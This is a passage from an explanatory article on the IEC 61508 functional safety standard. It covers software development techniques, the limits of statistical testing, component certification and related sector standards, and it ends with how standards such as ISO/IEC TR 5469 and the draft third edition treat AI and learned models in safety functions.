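Semi-formal methods include diagrams with defined meanings, such as charts of a system's possible states. Formal methods use mathematical notation, which lets developers prove that a specification has certain properties. Where the table gives two options for the assessor's level of independence, the higher level applies if the design is new or complicated.

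Developers' tools can also introduce errors. Part 4 puts them in three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that ends up in the running program. A T2 tool, such as a test coverage analyser, can miss a defect but can't create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, can put an error into the program, so developers need evidence that it conforms to its specification. A compiler that works properly can still do harm if its optimiser removes defensive code that appears to have no purpose. The 61508 Association therefore treats any change of optimisation setting as a significant modification of the safety software. According to IEC, the third edition adds requirements for regression testing and an annex on tools.

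### Do the techniques deliver the failure rates?

Most of these practices are sensible, but nobody has shown that the techniques listed for SIL 3 produce software that fails a tenth as often as the techniques for SIL 2. Redmill argued that good development processes do not necessarily achieve the SIL, and that nobody can prove it when they do. He cited a warning by Hamilton and Rees against the argument "I followed the SIL 3 process, therefore I have a SIL 3 system". In *SILs and Software* (2005), Bishop found "no technical basis" for linking the recommended techniques to the failure rates. Bishop also pointed out that larger programs tend to have more faults. A process that leaves 3 faults in a program of 1,000 lines might leave 3,000 in one of a million lines, yet the tables recommend the same techniques for both programs.

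Testing the finished software can't always show that it meets its safety integrity level. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini, whom Redmill cites, argued that testing can demonstrate reliability only up to a practical limit. If a system fails at a constant rate r, its chance of surviving t hours without failure is e^(−rt), which falls to 1% when rt is about 4.6. Showing with 99% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁸ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 4, therefore takes about 460 million hours without a failure, or over 52,000 years for a single unit.

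Redmill went too far in treating measurement as impractical for software-based systems in general. The tank trip's hardware, with two channels and realistic tests, uses about half of the 0.005 target, leaving about 0.0025 for software. Roughly 1,840 simulated overfills without a failure would support that figure with 99% confidence, and running that many on a test rig is practicable. The simulations would have to resemble real overfills, including the plant faults that come with them, and any change to the software would put the result in doubt. But for low demand functions at SIL 1 or 2, statistical testing can provide some of the evidence that the technique tables can't.

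Bishop proposed a way to estimate the highest failure rate to expect from software with a given number of faults. Testing will probably reveal a fault that causes failures often, and a fault that almost never causes them does little harm, so the faults in between add most to the failure rate after testing. If N faults remain when testing begins, testing lasts T hours under realistic conditions, and developers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure, the expected failure rate afterwards is at most N/(eT), where e is about 2.718. To meet SIL 3 after 10,000 hours of testing, software could start with no more than 0.0027 dangerous faults on average, which means it would need a 99.7% chance of having none.

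Bishop then applied the formula to a real system of 200,000 lines, developed with a process that complied with SIL 1. The developers found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained when operational testing began. After 1,060 hours of testing, the formula's worst-case prediction was a dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours, while SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures. The system then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the prediction was probably too pessimistic, but even Bishop's most optimistic guess was only 14,000 hours.

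This is decent evidence that complying with the SIL 1 process does not guarantee the SIL 1 failure rate. But it comes from a single anonymised system, and 3,000 hours is far too short to measure that system's true failure rate. Bishop suggested that the same process could meet the SIL 1 target for a program of 10,000 lines. That holds with 10,000 hours of testing, but not with the 1,060 hours this project had.

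IEC concedes much of the objection. The 2025 draft of Part 1 describes the requirements on systematic faults as "based on experience and judgement from practical experience gained in industry" and says that the probability of systematic failure generally can't be quantified. It still allows a company that has met all the requirements to claim that a safety function achieves its target failure measure. This convention is defensible, since regulators and buyers need some way to accept software that nobody can test for 52,000 years, but it gives no evidence that the company's claim is true.

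### What a certificate covers

Independent bodies such as exida and the TÜV organisations certify components. A "SIL 3 certified" transmitter is one that a certifier has judged suitable for a SIL 3 function, provided the buyer follows its safety manual. The certificate normally covers the transmitter's systematic capability and failure data. It may also set conditions, such as requiring two transmitters for SIL 3 and allowing one alone only for SIL 2.

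The transmitter's certificate can't establish that the tank trip is SIL 3, or even SIL 2. The trip's SIL also depends on the other parts, how they are connected, how often technicians test them and whether the trip level is right. In the Association's example, the valves account for about 80% of the calculated failure probability, so a better certificate for the transmitter would hardly matter. The draft of Part 1 states that the standard does not assign a final SIL to part of a safety function.

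Buyers also need to check what a certificate covers. The 61508 Association tells assessors to confirm that the project will use the certified software version, and that the certificate covers the project's hardware and development tools. Some certificates leave out communications software. Certification also does not bind the regulator. The HSE took part in meetings on the Association's guide, but its inspectors need not accept an assessment based on the guide as sufficient evidence that software is safe.

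Redmill considered it incorrect to speak of "a SIL X component", and wanted suppliers to provide a small safety case with details of development, assessment, testing and past use. The safety manual partly meets this need. It must state the assumptions behind the component's safe use, its known outstanding problems and the constraints the buyer must observe, and give evidence for its claims.

The third edition distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a function requires and the SC an element achieves. This makes "SC 3 transmitter" a more accurate label than "SIL 3 transmitter", though suppliers will probably take a while to give up the familiar one. In 2005, Bishop asked for a separate term for the integrity of components, which SC largely provides. Bishop also asked for a better rationale for the choice of techniques at each SIL, based on how many faults they leave behind, but IEC's list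 of significant changes to Part 3 doesn't include one.

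## Standards built on IEC 61508, from process plants to AI

The tank's owner would probably apply IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, rather than IEC 61508 itself. A sector standard like this usually keeps the safety lifecycle, the distinction between random and systematic failures, and the grading of each safety function by risk. It changes what depends on the industry, such as how engineers choose the grade, how often they expect demands, and what evidence from past use they may count.

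| | IEC 61511 | IEC 62061 | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Process plants | Machinery | Road vehicles |
| Grades | SIL 1 to 4 | SIL 1 to 3 | ASIL A to D |
| Typical demand | Rare | Frequent or continuous | Mostly continuous |
| Main edition | 2016, amended 2017 | 2021, latest amendment 2026 | 2018 |

Sector standards also influence IEC 61508. Gofore gives this as one reason for the third edition, because ISO 26262 had already dealt with many of the technical developments of the past decade.

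### Process plants: IEC 61511

IEC 61511 is for the people who design, install and run a plant's safety systems, and it leaves much of device development to IEC 61508. Slides from ISA (2024), a society of automation engineers, divide the work in the same way. For the tank, the maker of the level transmitter follows IEC 61508 to design the hardware and built-in software. The engineers who choose the transmitter, connect it to the valve and plan the proof tests follow IEC 61511. They can also program the trip under IEC 61511 if they use a restricted language made for such controllers, but they must follow Part 3 of IEC 61508 if they use a general-purpose language such as C.

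IEC 61511 allows the owner to use a transmitter that was not developed to IEC 61508 if there are good records of how it performed in similar service. It calls this "prior use". The standard also limits the credit for an alarm in the ordinary control system to a tenfold reduction in risk, the figure the tank's engineers assumed.

The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 dropped the safe failure fraction from its redundancy rules and adopted a short table derived from Route 2H. The tank's two-channel trip would therefore pass the redundancy check for SIL 3. VDE Verlag's catalogue lists a complete set of IEC 61511 dated June 2026, but a set can have a newer date than most of its parts, so buyers should check the date of each part.

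### Machinery: IEC 62061 and ISO 13849

IEC 62061, the standard for machinery, uses only the hourly measure, PFH, because an operator may open the guard over a machine's blade many times a day. Its highest level is SIL 3. The first edition followed IEC 61508 closely. In a corrected table in IEC's *Functional safety of safety-related electrical, electronic and programmable electronic control systems* (2008), the redundancy limits are those of IEC 61508 for type B components, with SIL 3 in place of every SIL 4. The current edition, which IEC (2021) extended to non-electrical technologies, also takes its definitions from IEC 61508. The latest change is IEC's five-page *Amendment 2* (2026).

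Machine builders can instead use ISO 13849, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It grew out of an older method that classified safety circuits by their structure. It grades safety functions in performance levels (PL) from a to e. PL b and c correspond to SIL 1, PL d to SIL 2 and PL e to SIL 3, while PL a is below SIL 1. The interlock on IEC's guarded blade, at SIL 2, would be PL d. Part 1 dates from 2023, and ISO (2026) has moved most of the old Part 2 into it and drafted a new edition of Part 2.

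The ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 methods can give different figures for the same circuit. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens example in which an emergency stop button cuts power through a safety controller and two contactors. The ISO 13849 method gives 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour and the IEC 62061 method gives 1.24 × 10⁻⁸, about 1.7 times as many. For the contactors alone, the figures differ by a factor of five. Both totals fall within the top grade, PL e or SIL 3, but the choice of standard could change the grade of a circuit close to a boundary.

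### Cars: ISO 26262

IEC 61508 works best where a protective system stands apart from the equipment it protects, as the trip does from the tank. In a car, the steering and brakes are part of the equipment, and their own failures are often the hazard. The driver can also sometimes prevent the accident. ISO 26262 therefore replaces SILs with automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A, the lowest, to D. Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales:

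- **Severity:** from S1, light or moderate injuries, to S3, injuries that are likely to kill.
- **Exposure:** how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, from E1, very rarely, to E4, more than 10% of driving time.
- **Controllability:** from C1, where at least 99% of drivers could avoid harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% could.

The motor of an electric power steering system could turn the wheels by itself at 100 km/h on a road with oncoming traffic. A head-on collision could kill, so severity is S3. Drivers spend much of their time on such roads, so exposure is E4. Few drivers could correct the steering in time, so controllability is C3. ISO 26262 combines the ratings in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same answer: 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. The steering fault's ratings add up to 10,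 so it is ASIL D.

The same fault at walking pace in a car park might be rated S1, E4 and C2, which add up to 7, or ASIL A. The requirement to prevent unwanted steering still gets ASIL D, the highest grade among its situations. If the motor were too weak to overpower most drivers, controllability at 100 km/h might improve to C2 and the grade would fall to ASIL C. The controllability rating is hard to test, because showing with 95% confidence that 99% of drivers would cope would take about 300 test drivers, all of whom would have to succeed.

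The conversion engineers often use, ASIL D to SIL 3 and ASILs B and C to SIL 2, is a rough guide at best. ISO 26262 suggests limiting random hardware failures to 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D and 10⁻⁷ per hour for ASILs B and C, with no limit for ASIL A. On IEC 61508's hourly scale, these are the upper limits of SIL 4 and SIL 3, each one level higher than the conversion gives.

The grades also measure different things. A SIL depends on how far one function must reduce a risk to reach a tolerable level, which a company or regulator chooses. An ASIL comes from fixed categories and takes account of what drivers can do to avoid harm. Two independent ASIL B elements can together meet an ASIL D requirement, two grades higher, while IEC 61508 allows combined elements to gain only one level of systematic capability. A supplier with a SIL 3 controller therefore has to compare the two standards' requirements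 before offering it for ASIL D steering.

ISO 26262 deals with faults, but a car can also cause an accident when every part works as designed, for instance if its camera software doesn't recognise a pedestrian. ISO 21448 (2022) covers these performance limits. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in 2024, builds on both to cover AI in road vehicles.

### AI in the 1998 and 2010 editions

The first two editions of IEC 61508 mention AI in one row of Part 3's table of techniques for software architecture: "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The table makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and lists it as not recommended at SIL 2 and above. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, from the chip maker Analog Devices, treats this as guidance against any use of AI above SIL 1.

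The row is narrower than that interpretation, because Part 7 describes the technique as a way to predict and correct faults in a running system. The row doesn't cover a neural network that detects people in camera images. Developers can also still use a technique marked "not recommended" if they justify it and the assessor agrees. But the tables give no guidance on how to develop a neural network for a safety function.

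### Three uses and three classes

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, was the first attempt by the two bodies to fill this gap. It gives information and sets no requirements. It distinguishes three uses of AI, which the tank can illustrate:

- **AI inside a safety function:** a neural network estimates the liquid level from a camera image, and the trip relies on it.
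- **A conventional safety function guarding AI-controlled equipment:** a learned controller fills the tank, and an ordinary trip closes the valve if the level gets too high.
- **AI used to develop a safety function:** engineers use a language model to write code or tests for the trip, which itself contains no AI.

The report also grades uses of AI by their influence on safety. The highest grade, A1, covers AI that can make decisions automatically in a safety-related system. The lowest, D, covers AI that can't affect the safety function because engineers have separated the two.

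It also puts AI technology in three classes, according to whether engineers know how to show that it has the properties a safety function needs. The February 2025 draft of the third edition of IEC 61508 uses these classes to set its scope:

| Class | Meaning | Draft of Part 1 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Engineers can develop and review it using existing functional safety standards | Covered |
| II | Existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that would give the required properties | Covered only together with ISO/IEC TS 22440 |
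| III | Engineers know of no set of methods that would give those properties | Not listed |

The class depends on the available methods as well as the algorithm. A small network might be class I if engineers can check every output, and a class III technology could move to class II if someone found a good way to verify it.

### The third edition

The IEC draft of Part 1 allows companies to apply SILs to the hardware that runs software of any class. A company could therefore claim a SIL for the processor running a class III network, but that SIL would cover only the processor's failures, not wrong outputs from the network.

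The draft parts are inconsistent about class III. The scope of IEC's draft Part 3 lists all three classes without attaching conditions to class II or III. This is probably a drafting mistake, since Part 1 sets extra requirements even for class II. The two parts also give different clause numbers for the class definitions. Part 3 adds little on AI because it only refers readers to outside guidance.

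The final wording could still differ. IEC's summary of the final draft of Part 1 mentions a clarification on AI and references to external guidance, but not which classes the edition covers. Its summary of the final draft of Part 3 no longer lists AI among the significant changes.

For class II software, the third edition relies on TS 22440, a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard. BSI, the British standards body, describes it as joint work by the AI committee and the subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508. It covers the same three uses as TR 5469. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. If the other parts are no further along, the third edition could appear before TS 22440 does.

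### Why learned behaviour fits badly

iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* contains a draft amendment, from April 2026, to EN 50716, the European standard for railway software. It explains the main difficulty well. Developers of ordinary software break the system's requirements into software requirements, then into components, and check each step against the one before. A machine learning model gets its behaviour from training data instead. Nobody can trace a requirement to a particular part of the trained network, and the data probably don't represent every possible input, so it is hard to show how much of the model's behaviour the tests cover.

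Developers can still use the usual methods to develop the training program, the model's code and the software platform that runs the trained model to the required SIL. But even if all of that code is correct, the model could fail to recognise a person on the track.

Khlaaf (2023) makes a similar point in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a position paper that reports no experiments. A model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so a rigorous design process gives little assurance about its behaviour. Techniques such as static analysis and formal verification, on which IEC 61508 relies at higher SILs, are also difficult, and perhaps impossible, to apply to learned models. Critics already doubt that these techniques deliver the target failure rates for ordinary software.

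More training doesn't necessarily help. ISO/IEC warns that training on additional common cases can steer a model away from rare but critical ones. If a model keeps learning after it enters service, its behaviour gradually departs from what the engineers tested. Each retraining would also count as a modification and reopen earlier phases of the safety lifecycle.

Khlaaf proposes defining an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work, and assessing the risks within it. For a self-driving car, the domain might be motorways in clear weather. Khlaaf extends the idea to general-purpose models, with categories for the application, the users and the ways of attacking the system. This is a sensible first step, because nobody can assess a model for every possible task. But Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate the probability of harm, and without that estimate engineers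 can't show that a system meets the failure target for its SIL.

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) reviews standards and research for the train maker Alstom, without testing a system. It reports that railways currently use AI only where safety doesn't depend on it. That seems to be true of learned models, but the paper's references include a rule-based expert system from 1991 in a railway interlocking, the equipment that prevents conflicting train movements. Engineers can read such rules directly, which they can't do with a neural network.

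The review contrasts the 80% to 99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for with the hazard rates that SILs allow. The two are not directly comparable, since accuracy is measured per decision and a hazard rate counts dangerous failures per hour. A model that made one safety decision an hour with 99% accuracy would average 0.01 errors an hour. If every error were dangerous, this would be 1,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1. A camera system makes far more than one decision an hour, although many of its errors would be harmless or last only a moment.

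Lefebvre Renard and colleagues recommend research on operational design domains, explanations of a model's outputs, and robustness. Some robustness methods can prove that a model's output stays the same for every input change below a certain size. If the proven margin is too small, the system can switch to a fallback. Such a proof is useful against small disturbances, but it doesn't show that the original output was right. The review also acknowledges that explanations produced after training only approximate how the model reached its result, and that for now the only safe option is a model simple enough to understand directly.

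### The case for a conventional guard

A conventional guard avoids most of these problems. If a learned controller fills the tank and an ordinary trip closes the valve at a fixed level, the engineers need to know how often the controller overfills the tank, and they have to keep the trip independent of the controller, but they don't need to explain the controller's decisions.

The original level control started an overfill 0.1 times a year. If the learned controller did so once a year, and the alarm still failed one time in ten, the trip would face 0.1 demands a year. Its PFDavg would then have to be at most 0.0005, which is SIL 3 instead of SIL 2. A SIL 3 trip is more demanding, but engineers know how to build one. The owner can also check a rate of one overfill a year against a few years of operating records, but nobody could use those records to check a claim that the controller fails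 at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

The guard needs a safe state that it can reach without the AI's help. A closed valve is one such state, but a walking robot falls over if the guard cuts its power. Ding and colleagues at Siemens studied this problem with a Unitree G1 humanoid that picked up small cubes in a partly enclosed cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. When a light curtain across the open side detected someone entering, a safety controller sent a wireless stop command. The robot then had to use its own control software to come to a balanced standstill.

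Established methods could assess the system only up to the point where the stop command left the safety controller. They couldn't assess the robot's response, because nobody has established how often its balancing software fails, and its onboard computer isn't rated for safety. In the Siemens emergency stop, two contactors respond to the command by cutting the power. Ding and colleagues therefore do not claim PL e or SIL 3 for the whole cell. They also haven't yet calculated failure rates for the light curtain and controller they installed, so the Siemens figures show only what equipment of this kind can achieve.

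They interrupted the wireless link in four ways, three times each, and the robot reached a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. This is encouraging for a prototype, but with only 12 trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 22% per stop, at 95% confidence.

The robot's stopping time also affects where the light curtain can go. Ding and colleagues estimate a worst-case response of about 1.1 seconds, including up to 1.0 second for the robot to stop. This assumes the normal wireless delay of up to 39 milliseconds. If the delay reaches 192 milliseconds, after which the system treats the link as lost, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a person would cover about 2 metres in that time, and the robot might be walking towards them. The curtain would therefore have to be at least 2 metres from the hazard, but this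 distance depends on the robot's stopping time, which nobody can certify.

One alternative is software that learns to predict whether the robot can still stop safely and intervenes before it loses that ability. Ding and colleagues note that this gives a probability rather than a certifiable guarantee. For now, a full enclosure that stays locked until the power is off may be better where the work allows it, because a robot that falls inside can't hurt anyone outside.
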